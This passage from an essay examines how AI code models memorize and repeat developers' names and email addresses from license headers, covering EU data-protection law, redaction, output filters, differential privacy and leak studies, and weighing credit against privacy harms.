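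Filtering by name is much cruder. In April 2024 a public figure complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for them. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person. A programmer in that position would lose credit for their work to keep one detail out of the model's answers. Email addresses are easier to filter because each is a distinct string that can be removed while leaving the name.

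ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once data are in a trained model, because nobody has an obvious way to take out one person's contribution. This is right about removing every trace of Ada's influence on the weights. It is too pessimistic about what she probably wants, which is for the model to stop giving strangers her address. A filter can do most of that, at least on a hosted service.

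### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It included a new Article 88c, which would have confirmed in the GDPR itself that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

The member states took most of a year to reach a position on this. Agence Europe (2026) reported that they opposed the article in April, although the EU's data-protection authorities had supported it on condition of safeguards. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* that the idea returned in a draft of May 21. In June, Truth on the Market noted in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the remaining reforms had largely moved into guidance and recitals, the explanatory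 passages of an EU law, which do not bind in the way its articles do.

On October 21, 2026, the Council, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position, which puts the provision back in its own article, now numbered 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that it would allow companies to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all processing for these purposes, whatever its legal ground.

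The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, considers this a disaster. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as outweighing people's rights, even the rights of people who have never been its customers. The Council's text mentions the right to object and companies' duty to put proper measures in place, but noyb points out that these references add no protection because both would apply anyway.

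Teachers' unions had made a more cautious version of the argument about a leaked draft in September. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) warns that recognizing a broad interest in AI could create a presumption in its favor and put individuals at a disadvantage. It also criticizes the draft for dropping safeguards from the Commission's version. One of these, an unconditional right to object, would have mattered a good deal to Ada, because under Article 21 she has to give reasons and the company can try to override them.

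The Council's case is mainly about costs and clarity. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister whose government led the negotiations, as saying that the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". His colleague Helen McEntee said that it would maintain high standards for privacy. Cornelißen adds that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, but that this has been legally contested and the article would settle the question. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* had criticized an earlier draft for leaving the matter to a recital, arguing that an explicit provision would give more legal certainty.

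The two sides disagree most about whether the balancing test would survive. Cornelißen thinks it would, because the article refers to a legal ground that includes the test. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. This reading seems more natural, and under it a company would still have to show that it needed Ada's address. But noyb's fear is reasonable as a prediction of how companies and some courts would apply the article, since a judge may hesitate to rule against an interest that lawmakers have specifically approved.

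The Council rejected the Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data so that information would count as personal only for those who could realistically identify the individual. noyb (2025) argued that lawmakers had no power to make the definition narrower than the one in the 1995 directive, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights relies on that earlier definition. The Council instead added an article on pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. According to Cornelißen, such data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it, but would become personal again if passed to someone who can. None of this would affect an intact header, which gives Ada's name in plain text. The new article could help a company that buys a dataset in which codes have replaced the authors' names, as long as the source code doesn't reveal who they are.

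Another part of the Council's position may be relevant to memorized addresses. It would require companies that find sensitive data left in a training set to delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers. The rule covers only special categories such as health data, but it would make output filtering an accepted fallback under the GDPR, and an AI company could cite it when Ada asks for erasure.

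The Council also wants to make it easier to refuse "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). This could make it harder for authors to find out what a company holds about them. Before the October agreement, Germany had proposed going further by sharply limiting people's rights to information and correction against AI companies, according to noyb's *KI* (2026). A limit on correction would hurt Ada most in the new-file case, where she complains that the model has credited her with code she didn't write.

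The Council's position is not law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* confirms that Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The two institutions can begin negotiating a final text only after Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. As of December 2026, companies must still justify their use of Ada's address under the existing GDPR.

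## The view that models should never output author identities

Both contextual integrity and the GDPR's balancing test require someone to judge whether an answer is appropriate, and that judgment can go wrong. A flat rule would avoid that judgment by forbidding a model from ever giving the name or contact details of anyone who wrote the code. The strictest version would keep Ada's name and address out of the answer in all four cases. Few developers have gone that far, but several have adopted part of the rule by redacting training data or filtering a model's answers.

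### Why a flat rule might work better than judgment

A model usually has to rely on the user's account to tell a contact request from a person look-up. Someone who wants to harass Ada can claim to have found a bug in her library. If the model refuses everyone, that lie won't get them her contact details.

People don't agree on these cases either. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to black out private details in documents such as emails, medical records and legal papers. The researchers had already divided the details into clear-cut ones, which nobody should share, and ones that depend on context. Participants removed 89.4% of the clear-cut details and 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Some removed every context-dependent detail and others hardly any. Two participants who saw the same context-dependent detail made different choices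 about a third of the time.

The participants did not look at code, but an address in a license header seems to be a context-dependent detail. If people are this divided, a developer can't train a model to satisfy all of them. Leading language models scored slightly better than the participants' pooled choices on these documents, 0.81 against 0.77. But on this benchmark, a model loses no points for keeping or removing a context-dependent detail unless it removes only part of it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models judge context.

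Whether it is better to refuse everyone depends on the stakes. Suppose Ada would object to a share q of the requests for her address. The model wrongly answers a fraction a of those, and wrongly refuses a fraction b of the others. Each unwelcome answer does harm H, and each welcome one does good G. Judging case by case is then worse than refusing everyone when

qaH > (1 − q)(1 − b)G.

If q is 10%, a is 30% and b is 10%, H has to be more than 27 times G. Ordinary spam is unlikely to meet that threshold. But G is small when the user could use the project's issue tracker instead, and H is very large if the person asking is a stalker.

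Another argument for the rule is that few programming tasks require an author's identity. Li and colleagues trained StarCoder on commits containing only the old code, the commit message and the new code, with no author field. StarCoder still outperformed every other open model of its time that handled several programming languages. The team didn't train an unredacted version for comparison, so it is unknown whether redaction hurt performance.

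A flat rule is also easy to audit. An auditor can send a model a million prompts and count the answers that contain something shaped like an email address. Under a contextual rule, the auditor would also have to decide whether each disclosure was appropriate, and the company could dispute every decision.

Finally, the rule protects people who never chose to publish anything, such as a developer someone else named in a "Cc" line. It also protects strangers whose addresses happen to match ones the model invents.

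### How the StarCoder team redacted its data

BigCode, a research collaboration with more than 600 members, created StarCoder. In 2023 the team set out to remove personal details from its training data and needed examples to train software to find them. Through the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, it paid 1,399 workers in 35 countries $7.30 an hour to label 12,000 files of about 50 lines each, in 31 programming languages. The workers marked names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords, access keys and other IDs. The team picked 7,100 of the files because software had already flagged something in them, which helped it get enough examples of rare types such as keys, and chose the rest at random.

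For names, email addresses and usernames, the workers also recorded whether the detail was in a license header, was a placeholder (such as a made-up address in an example) or was neither. The team wanted license headers marked separately because authors usually provide those details voluntarily to get credit, so they might not need redacting. The workers applied 22,950 labels in all, including these:

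| Type | License header | Placeholder | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 | 10,018 |
| Names | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 | 5,900 |
| Usernames | 503 | 328 | 780 | 1,611 |

More than half of the names and almost a third of the email addresses were in license headers. These shares may differ in public code as a whole, because the team deliberately enriched its sample with personal details.

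The team then trained a small model, with about 125 million parameters, to detect these details. It was poor at telling license headers and placeholders apart from everything else, so the team merged the categories. As a result, the final software applied something close to a flat rule, although the team had planned to consider context. It replaced names and email addresses in license headers with generic markers, just as it did elsewhere.

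The redaction had some deliberate gaps. The detector was right only about half the time when it flagged a username, so the team left usernames in source files alone. To reduce false alarms, the software replaced a name only if it contained a space, so it would replace "Ada Example" but not "Ada". In GitHub issues, the team replaced participants' usernames with numbered labels, but not the usernames of people who were only mentioned, even though those people had the least say in whether they appeared there.

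The project also had to collect real personal details to learn how to remove them. BigCode therefore restricts access to its *PII dataset*. Applicants must give their own contact information and agree to use the dataset only for training or testing redaction software, and not to share it.

### What the merged categories mean for judging by context

The StarCoder project shows that contextual rules can be hard to apply to hundreds of gigabytes of code. It is weaker evidence that no software could apply them well. StarCoder's detector was tiny by current standards, and a license header is usually easy to recognize from its position and the word "Copyright". A current language model could probably do this well, although running one over an entire training set would take much more computing than the 800 hours on graphics processors that StarCoder's detector needed.

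A better detector would not solve a more basic problem with contextual integrity. When a developer redacts training data, nobody has asked for it yet, so there is no recipient or transmission principle to examine. The address in Ada's header could later help a user report a bug or help a stranger find her, but the developer has to treat both cases the same way. A model can treat the two requests differently only if the developer leaves the address in the training data or lets the model look it up when a user asks.

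### What the detector missed and what it wrongly removed

In tests, the detector found 98.94% of the email addresses that the workers had marked. At that rate, it would miss about 10,600 addresses in a million. It found 97.38% of the names, but its precision for names was 86.45%, so about 14 of every 100 pieces of text that it flagged as names were something else. In code that contained a million names, it would miss 26,200 and wrongly flag about 153,000 other pieces of text, some of which could be parts of a program that the model needs to learn from.

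These figures date from before the team added its rules against false alarms, such as requiring a space in a name, so the final precision was probably higher. But the test files came from the enriched sample. Ordinary files contain fewer personal details, so a larger share of their flags tend to be wrong.

Email addresses are much easier to find than names. Even a regular expression, a fixed text pattern that needs no machine learning, found 97.47% of them with 96.20% precision. A developer can therefore enforce an absolute rule on email addresses fairly easily, while the same rule on names will damage more of the data.

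Repeated headers complicate the miss rate. Suppose Ada's address appears in 200 files and the detector has a separate 1.06% chance of missing each copy. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.9894^200 ≈ 88%.

One surviving copy of an address would do little harm, because models mostly memorize text that is repeated in their training data. But an author's header is nearly the same in every file, so the detector probably catches all the copies for most authors and misses most of the copies for a few. Those few would include anyone with an unusually formatted address, and a model is most likely to memorize the addresses that survive in hundreds of files.

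Li and colleagues acknowledge that StarCoder may still produce personal details. The model's license forbids generating or spreading such details to harm others, but anyone can download the model, so the ban is hard to enforce.

### What newer open datasets remove

The 2023 redaction still affects new models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose training data includes part of StarCoder's dataset, with names, passwords and email addresses removed. Developers who reuse the dataset don't have to redact it themselves, but any mistakes in the redaction remain in their training data. The dataset reflects authors' opt-out requests only up to February 9, 2023, so someone who objected later may still be in it.

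*The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, takes a narrower approach. Its creators replaced email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, bank and credit-card numbers and web addresses with generic strings, but personal names are not on their list. Applied to code, this would remove Ada Example's email address but keep "Copyright (c) 2019 Ada Example", which would satisfy most of the argument for credit. Removing web addresses is more of a problem because some authors ask to be credited with a link.

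### Copilot's output filter

Redaction doesn't remove details that a model invents or finds on the web while it works, but a filter on the output can catch these too. GitHub's Copilot has one, according to *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, a guide by Salva, the company's vice president of product. Each response goes through a server that checks it for offensive language, relevance, bugs and "unique identifiers". If the server finds an email address, a GitHub URL, an IP address, or a password or key written into the code, it cuts the response short.

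Salva's list does not include names. The filter would stop Copilot from giving out Ada's address in a person look-up, but it could let her name through in the header of a new file, which would be a false credit even without her address.

The guide is undated and mentions only OpenAI's models, but Copilot now offers other companies' models too, so the filter may have changed. GitHub is more cautious in its Copilot FAQ. In an answer from February 2024, it says it "can't guarantee" that Copilot will never output personal data, because the GDPR defines the term so broadly. It adds that in tests Copilot sometimes suggested what looked like personal data, but that this was typically made up. GitHub's caution is compatible with a working email filter, since names are personal data too.

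Cutting a response short is a crude way to withhold an address. If Copilot reproduced Ada's file and the filter cut it off at her address, the user would get half a copyright line and lose the license and all the code below it. Replacing the address with a marker would keep the rest of the file. A filter would also catch addresses that don't belong to anyone, such as the placeholders that made up 14% of the email addresses in the StarCoder sample. The standard address for downloading a GitHub repository over a secure connection also looks like an email address, so a simple filter could block ordinary setup instructions.

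### Training with differential privacy

A developer can also try to prevent memorization during training. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the result. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example, let M be the training procedure, and let O be any set of possible outcomes. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

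Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without Ada's header has a one-in-a-million chance of printing her address. If the developer includes her header and trains at ε = 4, that chance can rise to at most about 55 in a million, plus δ. At ε = 10, the limit is about 2%, which is a weak guarantee.

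Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, each example adjusts the model's parameters. Private training shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, averages the adjustments and adds random noise. Ada's line in a header then has little effect, but the model still learns the wording of the MIT License because thousands of files share it.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *PrivCode*. They trained a small model on sensitive code with differential privacy and had it write new code. They discarded any that didn't run or didn't match its instructions, then trained a larger model on the rest. Because the larger model wasn't trained on the sensitive code itself, its training needed no added noise.

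To test the protection, they planted five invented details in the sensitive code: an email address, a name, an IP address, a password and a username. They then gave the finished models ordinary programming requests and counted how many of the five appeared in the answers. This table gives the average for four larger models.

| Copies of each planted detail | Leaked without differential privacy | Leaked at ε = 4 |
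|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% |
| 100 | 75% | 0% |

This is an impressive difference, but it rests on only five details, and the researchers did not report a determined attempt to extract them. The private method also lowered one of the larger models' score on HumanEval, a standard programming test. That model solved 66.5% of the problems, compared with 80.5% after ordinary training on the sensitive code. On another test, the same model did better with the private method, scoring 78.3% against 72.5%.

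In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) measured memorization of license text directly. They fine-tuned six code models on 25 recent Python projects, with and without differential privacy, then tested whether each model could complete a passage given its first half. License passages were the most memorized type. Differential privacy reduced their memorization by about 70% even at ε = 10, but they remained the most memorized. The 70% figure is rough because only about 21 of the 3,000 test passages (0.7%) were license text. The researchers found no significant loss of programming ability, though a comparison of six models could easily miss a small one.

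Differential privacy fits Ada's situation less well than these results suggest. In both experiments, the researchers applied it only when further training models that had already learned from large amounts of public code. If Ada's header was in the original training data, the noise was added only after the model had trained on it.

The guarantee also applies to each snippet of code, not each person. For someone whose details appear in k snippets, the factor e^ε grows to e^(kε). With ε = 4 and only five copies of Ada's header, that is about 485 million, so the guarantee gives her practically no protection. The planted details stayed hidden even with 100 copies, which suggests that the method works better in practice than its guarantee. Liu and colleagues also treat the prompt as public, including any code before the part the model has to complete, so Ada's header could be unprotected depending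 on how a developer divides up the file.

Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from printing identities, either. Catal and colleagues point out that a model trained this way still learns the format of details such as email addresses. So it may put invented details in a license header, which protects Ada but not a stranger whose details happen to match. To enforce the flat rule, a developer would still need an output filter.

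### What the rule costs

The clearest drawback is that authors lose credit. If a model reproduces Ada's function, a strict rule prevents it from printing the copyright notice that her license requires, even though nobody has asked her whether she prefers privacy to credit.

The rule can also damage existing notices. Coding agents often rewrite a whole file to change a few lines. If a filter removes Ada's name from the header, the user's copy breaks the license, and the user may not notice. The filter could also remove names from the sign-offs in a patch that an agent moves from one version of the Linux kernel to another.

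Some of the blocked requests would come from the authors themselves. Ada might ask an agent to put her usual header on a new file, update the project's AUTHORS file or correct her address in .mailmap. She already knows her address, so refusing protects nobody. A strict rule would also stop a model from saying who created Linux, a fact found in any encyclopedia.

A user who wants to contact a maintainer is less affected if the model can send them to an issue tracker. But a filter like the one Salva describes also cuts off GitHub web addresses, so it could block the tracker link as well as the maintainer's email address.

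### How defenders reply

Defenders can narrow the rule to block only contact details. Most of the harm in looking up a person comes from the address, and software finds addresses far more reliably than names, which provide most of the credit. This compromise keeps much of the rule's appeal, but it doesn't stop a model from putting a false author name in a new file. A developer could prevent that separately by having the model leave the author line blank for the user to fill in.

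Supporters of this view can also say that credit should come from code-matching tools, not from a model's memory. This is a good answer when such a tool is available and finds the right file, but otherwise the author gets no credit.

Another reply is that leaving out an author's details is easier to fix than revealing them. A user can fill a gap in a header in a minute, but Ada can't take back her address once a stranger has seen it. This argument works well for visible gaps but badly when a model reproduces her function without a notice, because the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

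The most useful concession is to exempt details that the user supplied. A filter can let an address through if it already appears in the user's own files or messages. Ada could then edit her own headers, and an agent could rewrite a file without damaging its notice. The check is mechanical, so an auditor can still test it. The exemption could not cover pages that an agent finds on the web, or anyone could get Ada's address by telling the agent to search for it. Developers would therefore need to track where each detail came from. The rule would then depend partly on who already has the information and how they got it, which also matter in contextual integrity.

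## How often models repeat real contact details, and what harm follows

Banning models from repeating authors' identities would have drawbacks, so it matters how often models give out real contact details and how that affects the people involved. Researchers have measured leaks several times, but only with prompts designed to draw out personal details or with models much weaker than today's. Nobody seems to have measured the harm from model output, so the evidence on harm comes mostly from cases that didn't involve AI.

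### Leaks from Codex

In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, the OpenAI model that GitHub Copilot used at the time. They wrote 512 prompts meant to elicit 19 kinds of personal information, from names and email addresses to medical records and passwords. They collected five outputs per prompt, or 2,560 in total, each at most ten tokens long.

OpenAI had not published Codex's training data, so the researchers couldn't check directly whether the model had memorized a detail. Instead, they filtered its outputs in three steps. First, they used a statistical test to remove outputs that seemed unlikely to come from the training data, which left 1,443. They then searched GitHub for these and kept the 124 with between 1 and 100 matches, because a string with no matches may be invented and one with thousands is probably a placeholder. Finally, two of the researchers read the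 124 outputs and confirmed 43 as leaks of real personal details.

Thirty of the 43 leaks were about someone other than the person in the prompt, often a person whose details appeared nearby in the same file. Prompts for email addresses gave 9 leaks in 220 outputs (4.1%), and seven of those were someone else's address. Dates of birth leaked most often, in 15 of 195 outputs.

The count may be too low. GitHub's search can't find files that their owners have deleted since Codex was trained, and the statistical test discards some real leaks. When the researchers tried the test on three models with public or partly public training data, it kept between 72% and 89% of the memorized outputs.

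Some of the 43 may also be coincidences, because a match on GitHub doesn't prove that the model memorized anything. A common first name followed by a date of birth could match a stranger's record by chance. Email addresses are much less likely to do so because they are more distinctive.

### Why 8% and 1.7% describe the same result

Niu and colleagues report that about 8% of their prompts produced leaks. They divided the 43 leaks by the 512 prompts, which gives 8.4%. Dividing by the 2,560 outputs instead gives 1.7%.

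The first figure is higher because each prompt had five chances to produce a leak. If every output leaks with probability q, the chance of at least one leak in n outputs is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 1.7% and n = 5, this comes to about 8%. With 50 outputs per prompt it would be more than half, although the model would be no leakier. (In practice, some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a leak, so the figure would rise more slowly.)

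The researchers wrote their prompts to produce leaks, so neither percentage is the rate in ordinary use. If one everyday request in 10,000 resembled their email prompts and 4% of those leaked an address, four answers in every million would contain a leaked address. The one in 10,000 is an invented figure, and no published study seems to give the true share. The calculation leaves out license headers, which a model may reproduce when nobody has asked for personal details.

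### What the researchers mean by contextual integrity

Niu and colleagues say that the 30 leaks about other people violate contextual integrity, citing Nissenbaum's 2004 paper on the theory, but they don't state which norms the leaks breached. They also don't describe the context in which each detail first appeared or the conditions under which people shared it, so a reader can't compare the original flow of information with the leak. In effect, they count a leak as a violation if the information is real and belongs to someone the prompt didn't ask about.

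That is a poor test of whether a flow is appropriate. If a user asks for a ring buffer and the model prints Ada's copyright notice with her code, the researchers' definition could count her address as a leak about someone else, although the notice belongs there. If a stranger asks for Ada's address and gets it, the leak is about the person in the prompt, but it is harder to justify. The 43 leaks are therefore a count of exposures, some of which were plainly harmful, such as the passwords, while others may have wronged nobody.

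### Memorization in older open models

Researchers can check for memorization directly if a model's training data is public. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generated 20,000 outputs, without any prompt, from CodeParrot, a small model trained on Python code from GitHub. The outputs contained 914 email addresses that also appeared in the training data, or about one for every 22 outputs, not counting addresses with the word "example" in them.

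This is better evidence of memorization than a match on GitHub. But it is poor evidence about everyday use, because a model given no prompt tends to begin at the top of a file, where license headers are.

The researchers also sorted 381 of the memorized passages by content and found license or copyright text in 216 of them. They then gave CodeParrot the opening line of a function, as a programmer might, and sorted another 381 passages, of which 222 contained license or copyright text. CodeParrot completed the function, then produced a license notice and import statements, which normally begin a file. A user could easily misattribute the function by assuming that the notice below belongs to it.

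*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) compared models of different sizes on 1,000 Python passages that one model had already reproduced. The researchers gave the other models a shorter piece of the preceding text. The largest code model they tested, with 16 billion parameters, reproduced 47% of the passages exactly, and the smallest model in the same series reproduced 10%. The researchers had chosen passages that were easy to extract, so the 47% doesn't measure the share of its training data that the model memorized.

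The largest model that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested reproduced 69% of the passages that were mainly data and 44% of those containing ordinary program logic. They noticed names, usernames and email addresses among the memorized passages but did not count them. Models may also memorize AUTHORS files easily, since these are mainly data, but the study covered only Python files.

### Five newer models

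In the most recent of these studies, *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (May 2026), Ge, Chen and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS) and two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1). They had each model write code for realistic programs that handle personal information, then looked for real details in the sample data it supplied for testing that code. Each model received 6,000 requests covering 15 kinds of information.

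The OpenAI models refused 39% of the requests on average, and the DeepSeek models refused 31%. Another language model screened out implausible details. The researchers then searched GitHub for the remaining details, again keeping those with 1 to 100 matches. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed an average of 105.7 leaks per OpenAI model (1.8% of requests) and 79.5 per DeepSeek model (1.3%). The paper's appendix gives slightly different totals.

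The next table compares the results for email addresses with those for Codex. The automated screening differed between the two studies, so the third row is only roughly comparable.

| Stage | Codex | OpenAI models (average) | DeepSeek models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs requested | 220 | 600 | 600 |
| Requests the model carried out | 220 | 198.3 | 200 |
| Left after automated screening | 114 | 152.3 | 116 |
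| Found 1 to 100 times on GitHub | 20 | 20 | 24.5 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 9 | 15.3 | 23.5 |

Most of the plausible addresses were never confirmed. For the OpenAI models, about 152 addresses passed the screening, but only 15 were confirmed as real details on GitHub. The rest may be invented or may come from deleted files or other websites. The study can't show which, and even an invented address may belong to someone.

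DeepSeek-V3 produced 35 confirmed addresses, more than any other model. That is 5.8% of all 600 requests, but 17.5% of the 200 it carried out.

The rates also depend heavily on the method. When Ge and colleagues left out one part of their method, they found only about 23 of 99 leaks that the full version had uncovered. They also reran the CodexLeaks method and confirmed 36 leaks in 3,850 outputs (0.9%), about half the rate that Niu and colleagues found for Codex. The lower rate might mean that newer models leak less, but the mix of prompts had also changed.

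The models may have copied or adapted some of the confirmed leaks from the requests rather than recalling them from memory. The requests included examples of realistic details, and some of these were fragments of leaks from earlier runs.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no comparable study of the strongest models of late 2026.

### How a leak compares with a search

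Niu and colleagues also compared Codex with a search engine by searching GitHub for the prompts behind the 43 leaks. They found personal details for only nine. This is weak evidence that Codex is almost five times as effective, because some searches returned thousands of results and the researchers read only the top ones. Few people would also look for a person by searching for a fragment of unfinished code.

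The researchers counted a detail as confirmed only if they could find it on GitHub. Codex may have made some details easier to stumble upon, but the study doesn't show that it revealed anything a determined searcher couldn't have found.

### What developers expect and want

Whether a leak matters to someone depends partly on what they expected when they published the information. Díaz Ferreyra, Imine and colleagues (2023), in *Developers Need Protection, Too*, surveyed 105 users of sites such as GitHub. Seventy-four felt safe publishing personal and project information there, while 59 said they were often concerned that others could collect their public information, so at least 28 agreed with both statements. Ten said their privacy had already been violated on such a site, but the answers don't show what had happened.

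These views are compatible, since someone may be happy for other developers to see their address and still dislike a company collecting it. The participants came from a paid survey panel and many had little experience, so they may not be typical of people who maintain widely used projects.

*Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (Geiger, 2017) reports what open-source users and contributors thought about credit. Of the 4,048 people who answered, 60.6% thought that contributors who want anonymity should be free to submit code uncredited, and the other 39.4% thought that records of authorship should be required. Supporting that freedom doesn't mean that the majority wanted their own names left out. In the same survey, 59% felt that they needed to make information about themselves available online for professional reasons, so publishing it was not entirely voluntary for them.

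Lemango (2024) interviewed 34 early-career developers, mostly students, for *Anonymity in Developer Communities*. When asked which details they most wanted to protect, 19 mentioned their name and 13 their email address. Six wanted to avoid conflict and unwanted contact. The question was about staying anonymous, which may explain why more of them mentioned names. Still, the answers suggest that a name may not be harmless even after a filter has removed the address next to it.

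Developers may also overestimate how well their settings protect them. *Exploring User Privacy Awareness on GitHub* (Alfieri, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,132 developers and found that they actively used GitHub's privacy settings. It also found private information in comments on pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code.

The clearest evidence of a mismatch between what developers think is private and what is public comes from *Privacy Rarely Considered* (2022), a study of website developers. The researchers recruited participants by emailing addresses in public GitHub commits. Recipients who asked how the researchers had found their address often pointed out that they had set it to "private". That setting hides an address on a user's profile but leaves it visible in earlier commits.

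After a complaint, a German state's data-protection authority examined the study. It concluded that GitHub users did not expect researchers to contact them through their commit addresses, and that this outweighed the public interest in the research. The researchers now recommend using only contact details that people have visibly published so the public can reach them. By this standard, Ada's address is fair to use if it comes from her license header, but not if it appears only in her commit log. If a model has memorized the address, users can't reliably find out from its output which of the two it came from.

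### An author's address on car screens

The best real-life comparison for a model that repeats license headers is the experience of Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who is the main author of curl. Curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, and companies build it into billions of products. Its license contains Stenberg's name and email address. *Emails* explains that manufacturers comply with the license by displaying it in places such as the "About" window of a car's entertainment system.

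Car owners who can't get help from the manufacturer sometimes find Stenberg's address in the curl license and write to him. One asked how to use the navigation system in a Toyota, and another wanted to know why the sound lagged behind the picture. Usually, Stenberg hadn't known that the product contained curl, and he couldn't fix the problem. He rarely replied, because even explaining the mistake took too much time and energy. But he found the messages interesting and sometimes charming. When people suggested using a different address in the license, he said the emails had never been a problem.

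In *I will slaughter you* (2021), Stenberg describes a very different message, an email he received that February with those words as its subject line. It contained only seven screenshots, one of which showed some of his code and his copyright line. He replied angrily. The sender answered that attackers had used the software to break in, and that the sender had lost a multimillion-dollar defense project as a result. Stenberg reported the threat to the Swedish police, and the sender later apologized.

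No AI was involved, and the manufacturers had complied with the license. The notice was accurate, and Stenberg had put the address in it. The trouble arose because the notice reached people who didn't know what it was for. To a frustrated driver, the only email address on the screen looked like customer support. A coding agent could cause the same confusion by building an app with an "About" window that lists each library's authors. This would comply with the licenses, but the app's users might write to those authors for help.

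The comparison is weaker in other ways. Few open-source authors have code in as many products as Stenberg does, so most would get much less mail. Unlike a car's screen, a chatbot can also answer drivers' questions and explain that the author of curl has no control over a Toyota's navigation system, which could reduce this kind of mail.

It is also unclear whether removing the address would have prevented the threat. The copyright line gave Stenberg's name, which anyone could have used to find a way to contact him through a search engine. If developers keep the credit but drop the address, this will probably stop casual messages more often than messages from determined people.

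### Unwanted mail

Unwanted mail is the best-documented harm from public developer addresses. ICTRecht, a Dutch legal consultancy, says that users frequently demanded that the GHTorrent project remove their addresses, and that many complained about unwanted invitations to take part in research. It suggests letting people opt out, or replacing each address with a hash so that researchers can match records but can't email anyone.

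Companies also send sales mail to addresses they scrape from GitHub, as developers have complained on Hacker News. A model that repeats addresses from memory adds very little for these senders, who want long, accurate lists and can already get millions of addresses from public commit data. Even with prompts designed to elicit email addresses, the models in these studies gave a confirmed address in only 3% to 4% of cases on average. A more realistic worry is that a language model can write a different message to each person on an existing list, mentioning their recent commits, but this doesn't require the model to reveal any address.

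A model could make more of a difference with ordinary users. Curl is in billions of products, yet Stenberg received a manageable amount of stray mail, so only a tiny share of the people who could see his address can have written to him. If a chatbot answered a question by recommending that the user email the maintainer, a much larger share would probably do so than if a search engine had shown them a mix of forums, manuals and issue trackers. No study seems to have counted the messages that developers receive because of a model's answer.

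### Threats and harassment

A threat does far more harm than a stray question, so even rare threats would matter. Someone who wants to threaten a particular developer needs that person's address, and Codex was bad at supplying it from memory. In the CodexLeaks test, only 2 of the 220 outputs for email prompts contained the address of the person in the prompt. But many of the prompts gave only a first name, which hardly identifies anyone. A model might do better with the full name of a well-known maintainer, whose address appears in hundreds of files, but a search engine would do well too.

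A model that can search the web is more dangerous because it doesn't depend on memory and can quickly combine scattered details into a profile. People already did this by hand. ICTRecht describes researchers who used developers' email addresses to find their Google+ profiles, and took their gender from those. With a search engine, users have to make these connections themselves, and an angry person may be more likely to build a profile of someone if it takes a minute instead of an evening.

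There seems to be no documented case of someone threatening an open-source author after a model gave out the author's address. This is only mildly reassuring, because a person who receives a threat rarely learns where the sender found the address. Stenberg could guess the source only because the sender attached a screenshot of the copyright line.

### Misattribution

Misattribution is a harm that a model can create itself, by writing a new file and putting Ada's name at the top. A search engine can show a page that credits the wrong person, but it doesn't write the page.

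In the OCaml case, other developers noticed the programmer's name while the code was still under review, so the harm was probably small. In a private project without reviewers, a false credit might stay in the file for years. There are no good figures for how often models give false credit, and the leak studies count real details wherever they appear without checking whether the person named wrote the code.

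The threat to Stenberg suggests how a false credit could cause serious harm. The sender saw Stenberg's name on some code and blamed him for a break-in. Stenberg had at least written that code. If a model puts Ada's name on an insecure file, people may blame her for a fault in software she has never seen, and she may struggle to prove she had nothing to do with it.

A model can also attach the wrong contact details to a person. In the CodexLeaks test, seven of the nine leaked email addresses belonged to someone else. If a user asks how to reach Ada and gets the address of another contributor in the same file, that contributor receives mail meant for Ada. A search result would at least show the page the address came from.

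### Deleted addresses and former names

People may remove their details from public code because, for example, they have changed jobs, left a violent partner or taken a new name after a marriage or gender transition. If a model repeats an old email address, messages sent there may go unanswered or reach whoever now controls the mailbox. If it repeats a transgender developer's former name, it can reveal the transition to colleagues who didn't know.

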